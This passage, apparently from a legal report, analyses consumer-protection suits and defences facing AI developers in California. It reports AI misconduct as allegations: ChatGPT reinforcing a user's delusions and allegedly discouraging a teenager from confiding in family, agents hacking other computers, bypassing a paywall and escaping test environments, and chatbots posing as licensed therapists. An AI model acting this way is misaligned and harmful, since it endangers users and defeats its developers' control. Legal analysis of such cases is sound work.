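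When Anthropic introduced these plans in 2025, the ordinary paid plan cost $20 a month and the plan with five times the usage cost $100. A customer who received only three times the usage could value it at $60 and say that she overpaid by $40 a month. She would not need a survey to measure the premium, and usage records could show whether her claim was true. A customer who complains that Anthropic or any other developer tested a model too little has no comparable unit for calculating her loss.

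### Arbitration clauses and public injunctions

Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that the company advertised as free. California's courts had generally refused to enforce clauses that banned class actions over such small sums. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the state's rule. If Larkmoor has a valid clause like this, the $12 million class claim becomes a million separate $12 claims, which hardly anyone would bring.

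Arbitration also narrowed the Tesla case. In 2023 a judge sent four of the five original owners to arbitration, and the class that another judge later certified consists largely of buyers who had opted out of the arbitration clause.

OpenAI's terms require arbitration and limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, filed for a ChatGPT user named Allan Brooks. Brooks argues that he never validly agreed, because the sign-up page had a large black "Continue" button and mentioned the terms only in a faint line of text above it, which a user had to leave the page to read. His complaint calls this a dark pattern, a design that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make. Courts have refused to enforce terms when the notice was too hard to see, but they often enforce them when a line of text sits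 next to the button, so the outcome could depend on the page's layout.

In California, an arbitration clause cannot take away a consumer's right to seek a public injunction, an order whose main purpose and effect is to stop unlawful acts that threaten future injury to the general public. The California Supreme Court set this rule in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), where a customer sued over the marketing of an insurance plan for credit card balances. Her arbitration clause barred her from seeking such an order either in court or before an arbitrator, and the court held that no contract can do that. A plaintiff who has lost money herself can ask for a public injunction without bringing a class action.

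The federal appeals court for the western states accepted the *McGill* rule in 2019 but later narrowed it. In *Hodges v. Comcast* (2021), a cable subscriber sought an order limiting what Comcast did with its subscribers' data. The court held that this was not a public injunction because it would benefit only those subscribers.

Nora's request would meet even this stricter test, because an order to post a summary on a public website would benefit anyone comparing chatbots, including people who have never used Larkmoor's. An order to add warnings inside a paid product looks more like the one in *Hodges*. Larkmoor could still delay her with a clause that requires customers to seek public injunctions from an arbitrator who has the power to grant them. *McGill* forbids clauses that rule out the remedy both in court and in arbitration, but it allows this one.

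### Who pays the lawyers

If Nora sues alone, she can win at most an order to post the summary and perhaps $12. To get paid, her lawyers would rely on section 1021.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure. It lets a judge make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees when a suit enforced an important public right, brought a significant benefit to the public or a large group, and cost more than the plaintiff's own stake could justify. A suit that forces a developer to disclose its training data is a good candidate.

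Judges typically calculate attorney's fees by multiplying reasonable hours by a reasonable rate. If Nora's lawyers spent 800 hours at $600 an hour, they could ask for $480,000, or 40,000 times her restitution. Critics see such ratios as evidence that lawyers bring consumer cases for their own benefit. But without such fees, nobody would enforce a duty whose breach costs each person a few dollars, unless a public prosecutor had time for it.

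Larkmoor might still owe the fee if it posted its summary a week after she sued. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the California Supreme Court allowed fees when a suit with merit causes the defendant to change its conduct without a judgment, if the plaintiff first made a reasonable attempt to settle. A lawyer who expects quick compliance therefore has good reason to write to the company before suing.

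When a class action produces money, the lawyers usually take their fee from it. If they received a quarter of the $12 million, each subscriber would get $9, minus her share of the cost of sending out the payments.

### UCL claims in the ChatGPT injury suits

The families and users who have sued OpenAI over suicides and mental health crises have suffered losses far greater than a subscription fee. Most of their claims are for negligence and defective products, and several plaintiffs have added a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law.

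| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff can win | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defect in a product, or a missing warning, caused the injury | Damages, including for pain and suffering | Jury |
| Negligence | Careless design or a careless failure to warn caused the injury | Damages, including for pain and suffering | Jury |
| UCL | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice caused a loss of money or property | Restitution and an injunction | Judge |

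Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. Their consumer protection claim alleges violations of section 401 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and of the state's ban on practicing psychology without a license. Adam's payments for a ChatGPT subscription are the loss of money that the claim requires.

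The criminal statute is awkward to use as a predicate law because the Raines would have to show that OpenAI acted deliberately, not only that it released a dangerous product. For the negligence claims, they need to show only carelessness.

In May 2025, Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks he spent more than 300 hours talking with it. According to his complaint, it persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments and communications, and helped him write warnings to security agencies. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He stopped believing this after Google's Gemini chatbot put the chance that his discoveries were real at close to zero.

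Tech Justice Law Project pleads all three prongs of the UCL for Brooks. On the unlawful prong, it argues that OpenAI practiced psychology without a license because ChatGPT used psychotherapy methods, such as open-ended questions and expressions of empathy, to change Brooks's feelings and behavior. At one point the complaint alleges more cautiously that OpenAI does business in a way that would break the law if an unlicensed person did it. OpenAI could treat that wording as a concession that the licensing law does not cover software. But the complaint also pleads that the conduct was unfair because it undermines the policy behind licensing, a theory that does not require a breach of the licensing law.

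In the UCL count, Brooks alleges little about loss except that he paid a monthly fee. Other facts in the complaint support a stronger argument. Within a week of his first questions about his theories, ChatGPT urged him to upgrade, writing that a subscription would "remove friction and let us collaborate almost like lab partners". If he bought it because the chatbot had convinced him that his discoveries were real, he resembles the buyer in *Kwikset* who paid for a lock because of a false label. Living in Ontario does not necessarily defeat his claim, since courts have applied the UCL for people outside California when the misconduct took place in the state.

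Restitution would be trivial. Two full years at $20 a month come to $480, while Brooks alleges that he lost his reputation and livelihood. Lawyers include the consumer protection count because it can lead to an injunction, whereas damages would compensate Brooks without requiring OpenAI to change anything. He wants the court to order safety warnings, design changes that reduce psychological dependency, and the deletion of models built from conversations OpenAI obtained without proper safeguards.

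The UCL count also gives these plaintiffs some protection if a court decides that strict liability does not apply to chatbots. Strict liability covers products, and developers argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, although a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The UCL covers any business practice, so a claim under it does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product.

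### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development

In the most ambitious private UCL case so far, four nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the plaintiffs are not asking for money. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. The order would also forbid AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

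The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- the recursive self-improvement of AI systems, in which AI builds better AI
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers
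- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control

No statute bans the first two by name, so the plaintiffs need a broader predicate law and rely on public nuisance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they cite both past incidents and potential future harm. The harms are to public health and to the use of property such as computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Hetzscholdt says the plaintiffs also rely on the unfair prong.

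The plaintiffs can point to events that support their claims about hacking and loss of control. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the complaint cites an attempt by AI agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Laws against unauthorized access to computers would fit some of these better than nuisance law does. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence concern harm that has not happened. A court can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but it will want evidence that the damage is likely. The plaintiffs plan to use the companies' own warnings as some of that evidence.

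Section 3493 of California's Civil Code could block private plaintiffs who base a UCL claim on public nuisance. It lets a private person sue over a public nuisance if it is specially injurious to that person, "but not otherwise". The companies could argue that these words expressly bar the suit, and the UCL's remedies give way when another law expressly says so. The nonprofits would answer that section 3493 limits nuisance actions, and that theirs is a UCL action with its own standing rule. *Stop Youth Addiction* supports them, since the plaintiff there relied on a criminal statute that only public lawyers could enforce. But the tobacco law in that case had no words like "but not otherwise", so this objection is more serious than the one Lucky Stores raised.

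The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, according to ABC News. That theory comes from *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of pressing doctors not to refer patients outside its network. The association's staff spent more than 200 hours advising doctors and responding to the policy, and the association argued that it had lost the value of their time.

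The California Supreme Court has held that an organization has standing if it spends resources to counter unfair competition that threatens a mission it already had, as long as the spending is separate from the cost of suing. The court had ruled in 2009 that an association cannot sue over its members' losses, so the organization must rely on its own spending.

Each nonprofit will have to produce records. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, can more easily say that AI incidents pulled its staff away from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder because AI safety is its purpose, and an organization that spends money on work it already planned to do has not obviously diverted anything. The Alliance could answer that the incidents forced it to drop other AI projects. The companies will also ask which of them caused which expense, since a group that reacted to OpenAI's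 attack on Hugging Face did not necessarily spend anything because of Meta.

The nonprofits' choice of a state court looks deliberate. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group cannot create standing in federal court by spending money to oppose a policy. The California case gives the nonprofits a much better chance, at least at the start.

The remedy may be the hardest part to win. A judge would have to decide whether a new model is more capable than the best model of November 2026, and models do not improve evenly. It could be unclear whether a model that was better at mathematics but worse at hacking broke the order. The order would also leave every other developer free to continue. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems substantial but thinks the complaint concludes too quickly that companies cannot control models they do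 not fully understand. People fly in aircraft and take medicines whose behavior no one can predict with certainty, and regulators manage the risk with testing and monitoring.

In September, before the filing, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. A narrower order, such as one requiring containment tests before a company gives its agents internet access, would be easier to write and to defend on appeal.

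Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Claims Journal. No defendant had filed an answer by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny. If the nonprofits fail on standing, the California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI, filed four days after theirs, could still resolve whether a developer that loses control of its agents has created a public nuisance.

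## Preemption, free speech and other defences

A developer can defeat a lawsuit even if it broke an AI law, by showing that the law is invalid or that another rule bars the claim. Borrowed enforcement is more exposed to these defenses than an ordinary deception claim because it depends on two laws. A UCL claim over a missing training-data summary requires both the UCL and AB 2013 to be valid, whereas a claim that Larkmoor lied about its training data requires only the UCL.

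### What Washington has done about state AI laws

Valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, a rule known as preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause in a statute. A court can also find implied preemption if a company could not obey both laws, or if the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to do.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It directed the U.S. Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the goal of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify onerous state AI laws and to deny some federal broadband money to states that have them.

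A president cannot displace state law just by instructing his own agencies, so the order left every state AI law in force. It also concerns only "State AI laws" and does not mention general consumer protection statutes. The order required White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state AI laws but spare otherwise lawful ones on child safety. That exception would probably protect the parts of the state chatbot laws that deal with minors.

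In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The department argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause by forcing developers to discriminate, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Three days later a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the act, and Colorado soon replaced it. PPC Land reports that the court's order also covers amending legislation, so it could delay enforcement of the replacement.

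### The FTC's theory that Section 5 overrides state law

The executive order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The agency released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. It took comments until July 31 and had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

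Suppose Larkmoor sells lenders a model that scores loan applicants and advertises it as the most accurate available. The company quietly adjusts the scores to avoid liability under a state law against discriminatory outcomes. The FTC would call this deceptive, because customers expect accuracy and do not know about the adjustment, and it would not accept compliance with state law as an excuse. The FTC concludes that a state law forcing a company into this position is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

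The weak point is that Larkmoor could obey both laws by telling the lenders about the adjustment. The FTC accepts that a clear and persistent disclosure avoids deception. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that state rules on transparency, risk management and discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. The law firm expects the FTC to argue instead that such rules obstruct Section 5 by pressing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully.

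Even a final statement would be guidance rather than a rule, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out, and a judge could disagree with it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the agency that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. Before the proposal appeared, Jung (2026) raised the same doubt in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, written for TechFreedom, a think tank that usually favors lighter regulation.

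The theory hardly affects general consumer protection law, because it applies to state laws that require deception, and UDAP statutes prohibit deception, as Section 5 does. AB 2013 and SB 53 also seem to fall outside it, since they require developers to publish information, not to change what their models write.

### Why the wording of a federal bill matters

Only Congress could clearly preempt the state AI laws, and lawmakers circulated two relevant drafts in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's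 *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

The UCL applies to every business in California, so the House wording would probably not preempt it. That wording would probably stop a plaintiff from using SB 53 as the predicate for a UCL claim, however. The plaintiff could cite *Rose* for the idea that a UCL suit does not "enforce" the law it borrows, but a federal judge interpreting an act of Congress would not have to accept California's description of its own statute.

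A deception claim would survive under the reasoning of *Altria Group v. Good* (2008). Federal law bars states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. Maine smokers sued under the state's UDAP statute, alleging that the company had deceived them by calling its cigarettes "light". The U.S. Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the duty not to deceive applies to all businesses and is not based on smoking and health. Similarly, a state that sues Larkmoor over a false claim about testing is enforcing a duty that does not target AI.

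Congress can write a much broader clause. When it deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred state laws "relating to" their prices, routes and services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this stopped state attorneys general from using their general consumer protection statutes against allegedly misleading fare advertisements. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), it also rejected consumer fraud claims over changes to a frequent flyer program, but it let the passengers sue for breach of contract because the airline had made those promises itself. If Congress barred state laws "relating to" AI, much of the nine states' case against OpenAI could fall, and customers would have to rely on any safety promises in their contracts.

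| Federal measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on state AI laws | Effect on general consumer statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | Directs agencies to challenge them | None |
| Justice Department's case against Colorado | Colorado has replaced the law | Challenges one on constitutional grounds | None |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | Treats a law as preempted if it requires deception | Little or none |
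| House draft | Not law | Suspends those that target model development | Probably none |
| Senate draft | Not law | Overrides them | Depends on the final wording |

### Copyright and the Unfair Competition Law

Section 301 of the Copyright Act already blocks some UCL claims against AI developers, because it displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright in the kinds of works that copyright covers.

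The novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of their books to train its models. In February 2024 a federal judge in California let them pursue a claim that training on the books without permission was an unfair practice under the UCL. In July she dismissed that claim in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, holding that the Copyright Act preempted it. Copyright covers books, and the claim was that OpenAI had used them without permission.

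Plaintiffs can't base a claim under the unlawful prong on a violation of the Copyright Act either. In *Kodadek v. MTV Networks* (1998), a man who said he was the first to draw the cartoon characters Beavis and Butt-Head brought an unfair competition claim based on his rights in the drawings. The federal appeals court for the western states held that federal law preempted the claim.

A state claim survives copyright preemption if it requires proof of something that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. AB 2013 easily passes this test because a breach does not depend on copying. Larkmoor would violate the law by posting no summary, even if it had licensed every book in its training data. A claim that Larkmoor falsely advertised its data as fully licensed would also survive, because the plaintiff would have to prove a misleading statement.

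An illustrator who wants payment for the use of her drawings must therefore sue under the Copyright Act, but AB 2013 can help her find out whether she has a case. A summary may show where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, although the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

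### xAI's attack on the training-data law

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its main argument is about property. Training datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public," as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, so a state that forces a company to reveal them takes its property. In January the company asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the law was also too vague and would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

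Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March. To show a taking, xAI had to identify information that qualified as a trade secret, but PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* reports that its claim was too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

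The ruling is a modest victory for California. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) notes that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not whether the law is constitutional. He wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That is less than the likelihood an injunction requires, but xAI could still win with better evidence. Popular AI reported that the appeals court heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28.

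The best precedent for xAI's property claim may be *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law as a taking of trade secrets. The law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand of cigarette to the state, which could then publish them. California's high-level summary of datasets reveals far less, and the legislature adopted that wording after a committee raised concerns about competitors. Even so, a developer that found an unusually good source of data could lose an advantage by naming it.

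### When a duty to disclose becomes compelled speech

Companies can challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which protects people from having to say what they do not want to say. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a seller to give buyers plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rule that made a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases tell clients that they might owe other costs. Under that decision, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

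In 2024, the appeals court hearing xAI's case limited states' power to require disclosures from companies. X Corp., another of Elon Musk's companies, had challenged a California law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that the reports probably required companies to express opinions on contested subjects, so it applied the strictest constitutional test.

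AB 2013 is closer to the lawyer's advertisement. It requires developers to disclose facts, such as whether they bought a dataset and when they collected the data, but also to describe how the datasets serve the system's purpose, which takes some judgment. California told the appeals court that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a supporting brief, described in its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

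SB 53 may be more vulnerable to this objection than AB 2013, because it requires developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, and experts disagree about that risk. California could answer that the required framework mostly describes the developer's own procedures. The law also regulates conduct by requiring the developer to follow those procedures.

If xAI wins its case, AB 2013 would no longer impose a valid duty on it, and other developers would quickly ask for the same protection. A UCL claim over a missing summary would then have no predicate law. But if Larkmoor had stated in a posted summary that it used no medical records when it had used thousands, a customer could still sue over the false statement. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and the duty not to mislead customers does not come from AB 2013.

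### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

Developers can also argue that a court restricts speech by punishing them for what a model writes. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) tested this argument in Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was fourteen, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google.

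Character Technologies compared the chatbots' output to films and video games, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

She also let Garcia's claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act proceed. Garcia alleged that the company had designed chatbots that presented themselves as real people and, in some cases, as licensed mental health professionals. The act excludes claims over a death, so this claim could not compensate Garcia for losing her son, but the ruling showed that a court may treat a chatbot's false description of itself as a deceptive practice by its developer.

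One trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts, and the opposing argument is serious. In their comments to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and shape a model's behavior. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression. They also asked the FTC to imagine an agency that made newspapers carry disclaimers whenever it thought their reporting was slanted.

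This argument is a much stronger defence against some claims than others. The same three groups accept that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing, billing and security claims. An enforcer therefore faces little risk from this argument when suing over a false advertisement about testing, but a high risk when alleging that a model gives politically slanted answers. Claims about a product's design fall in between. A judge could order OpenAI to verify users' ages without deciding what ChatGPT may write, but enforcing an order that ChatGPT not encourage emotional dependence would require someone to read and judge its conversations.

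When a chatbot tells a patient "A doctor has checked this answer", it is making a factual claim about the product she is using, much like an advertisement. The same sentence in a story she asked it to write would not mislead anyone. Enforcers should be able to tell the two cases apart, but they will need to see the whole conversation.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a forum is usually not liable for a lie that one of its users posts. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so it can defeat UCL and UDAP claims, including those brought by an attorney general.

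Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content that it is even partly responsible for creating or developing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website made people looking for housing state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them accordingly. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the site had helped develop that content and so was not immune for it.

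A chatbot's developer seems to have a weaker case than Roommates.com, since a user supplies only a prompt and the model writes the answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that a system that generates poetry or polemics does more than select other people's content. The two members of Congress who wrote Section 230 have also said it does not cover generative AI. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case.

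Developers have a stronger argument when a model repeats someone else's words. If Larkmoor's chatbot searches the web and quotes a dangerous dose from a health forum, Larkmoor looks more like a search engine. But if the chatbot rewrites the post as its own confident advice, Larkmoor has contributed to the harm. The immunity does not obviously apply to the attack on Hugging Face, where the states object to what OpenAI's agents did to other computers.

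Section 230 does not protect a company from claims over its own promises. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the family of a teenager who had killed himself sued over an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban bullies. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Section 230 barred the defective design claims. But it let the misrepresentation claims continue because the family was trying to hold the company to its own promise, not treat it as the publisher of the bullies' messages.

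### Fair notice

The Constitution's due process guarantee prevents the government from punishing a company that could not have known its conduct was illegal. AI developers can argue that they cannot work out from a word like "unfair" how to isolate a test system or when a model is ready for release.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card data from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and failed to use firewalls. Wyndham argued that it had not received fair notice of the precautions the FTC required. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the company was entitled to notice that the statute might cover its conduct, but not to a list of required precautions. Companies already had to compare the likely harm with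 the cost of preventing it, and Wyndham had little reason to be surprised after the earlier breaches.

The objection is stronger for AI than it was for hotel computers, because developers have few decided cases to study. TechFreedom (2026) wrote that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appeared to have led to a ruling on the merits. The Philadelphia court gave some weight to a security guide and earlier complaints that the FTC had published, but settlements about robot lawyers and weapon scanners give developers little guidance on containing AI agents.

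A developer's own documents can give it notice. If Larkmoor's framework calls for a particular safeguard, the company cannot plausibly claim it did not know the safeguard mattered. Past incidents also give notice, as they did in Wyndham's case. OpenAI could argue that it had no warning before the first agent escaped its test environment, but it has reportedly admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times.

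### Whether judges should set AI safety policy

Because the UCL's remedies are discretionary, a California court can decline to hear a claim that would require it to make complex economic or regulatory policy, a doctrine called judicial abstention. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a patient alleged that nursing homes provided fewer hours of care than a statute required. A Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case because the state's health department was better equipped to determine which facilities and employees the statute covered.

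Judges do not abstain just because a subject is technical. In *Klein v. Chevron* (2012), drivers complained that they got less fuel in each gallon in hot weather because gasoline expands. The trial judge thought this was a matter for the legislature. A Court of Appeal reversed, reasoning that abstention is generally appropriate only if there is another way to resolve the complaint.

An AI developer would have trouble meeting that condition. No California agency licenses frontier models or decides how developers must contain them, though SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The argument would be stronger if Congress adopted the Senate draft and gave the federal government power to block unsafe models, because a judge could then leave the decision to the body Congress had chosen.

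Cases also differ greatly in how much policy a judge has to make. A judge can tell whether Larkmoor posted a summary by visiting its website. The state's suit against OpenAI requires more policymaking. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of testing models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public", and a judge will have to decide what was necessary. The claim that OpenAI misdescribed its sandboxes requires less policymaking, because the company chose the standard itself.

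Enforcers can reply that legislatures left the words open on purpose so that courts could deal with unforeseen practices. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), a case about the marketing of a mortgage payment plan, the California Supreme Court held that defendants facing civil penalties under the UCL have no right to a jury, partly because the legislature expected judges to apply the law's broad standards with the flexibility of a court of equity. A judge also has to explain the decision in writing, and an appeals court can correct it.

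That reply is least convincing in the nonprofits' suit to freeze frontier development. Anyone who might benefit from a better model has an interest in the outcome, and almost none of them will be in court. A judge could hear experts on how dangerous the models are, but deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for their benefits is close to the policy choices that California's courts have declined to make under the UCL.

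## How class actions and agencies change a developer's incentives

A developer may have little reason to be careful even if a court would reject all of its defenses, because the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it expects breaking the rule to cost more than following it. A simple economic model of this comparison shows why a private class action and an attorney general's suit can affect the same developer very differently.

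### The deterrence formula

Suppose that skipping a precaution saves a company an amount C and causes harm H to other people. There is a probability q that a court will hold the company liable, and it will then have to pay a sanction S. The expected sanction is q × S, so a company that cares only about money takes the precaution if

C < q × S

Society is better off with the precaution whenever C is less than H. The company's choice matches society's interest when q × S equals H, which means that the right sanction is

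S = H ÷ q

If enforcers catch one violation in four, the sanction must be four times the harm for the expected penalty to equal the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in their survey *law, public enforcement of*, trace this formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who essentially stated it in 1789. The economist Gary Becker (1968) revived the subject in *Crime and punishment* by treating the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as choices a government makes. Because catching offenders costs a lot and raising a fine costs little, his analysis implies that governments should set very high fines and catch few people.

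Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to set every fine at the maximum. People consider huge fines for small offenses unfair, and if every offense carries the same fine, an offender has no reason to choose the less harmful one. They also note that offenders respond to how likely they think a penalty is. A first successful case against an AI developer could therefore change the behavior of others that had assumed nobody would sue.

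### One breach and two enforcers

Larkmoor has a million subscribers in California, who pay it $240 million a year. It advertises that doctors test every version of its chatbot. The tests would cost $6 million a year, but they are worth having because, if the company skips them, the chatbot's bad advice does $20 million of harm, mostly in hospital bills.

Suppose a class action has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, since any lawyer can read the advertisement. The court would order restitution of $12 million, the extra dollar a month that subscribers paid because they believed the advertisement. The attorney general has many other industries to watch and only a 10 percent chance of bringing and winning a case, but can ask for a penalty. The table compares a penalty of $100 per subscriber with the UCL's maximum of $2,500.

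| Enforcer | Chance of liability | Sanction | Expected sanction | Sanction that would match the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | 40% | $12 million | $4.8 million | $50 million |
| Attorney general, at $100 per subscriber | 10% | $100 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| Attorney general, at the maximum | 10% | $2.5 billion | $250 million | $200 million |

If Larkmoor faces only the class action, it skips the tests, because skipping them saves $6 million and it expects to pay $4.8 million in the suit. The class would have to win $50 million to change that calculation fully, but a court cannot award that much as restitution to people who overpaid by $12 million.

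The threat of a $100 million penalty is enough to make Larkmoor test. If the tests cost $15 million, the threat would not be enough, even though the tests would still prevent more harm than they cost.

At the maximum penalty, the expected sanction is more than twelve times the harm. This matters little for a false advertisement, since Larkmoor can avoid the penalty by telling the truth. It matters more if the state calls the chatbot's design unfair and nobody knows how much testing a judge will consider adequate. Larkmoor might then spend $50 million to prevent $20 million of harm, or withdraw a chatbot that helps many more people than it hurts.

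Restitution can also be too high. Suppose Larkmoor's training-data summary leaves out a detail that matters to a few readers, causing them $100,000 of harm in total. If a court accepts that the omission raised the price by a dollar a month, the expected sanction is again $4.8 million, 48 times the harm.

Judges and juries also make mistakes, and Polinsky and Shavell show that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does. If Larkmoor would face a 5 percent chance of a $100 million penalty even after running the tests, testing cuts its expected sanction from $10 million to $5 million. That saving is less than the $6 million the tests cost, so the company no longer runs them. Clear duties, such as the duty not to lie about testing, reduce this problem because a company that complies can prove that it did.

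### What private plaintiffs add

Private suits raise q. Engstrom's *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* summarizes the usual case for them: private lawyers bring information, expertise and money that agencies lack, and they can act when the industry has captured its regulator. Private lawyers also pay for their own investigations, which matters in a state like Colorado, where the legislature initially funded two-fifths of a full-time position to enforce its AI law.

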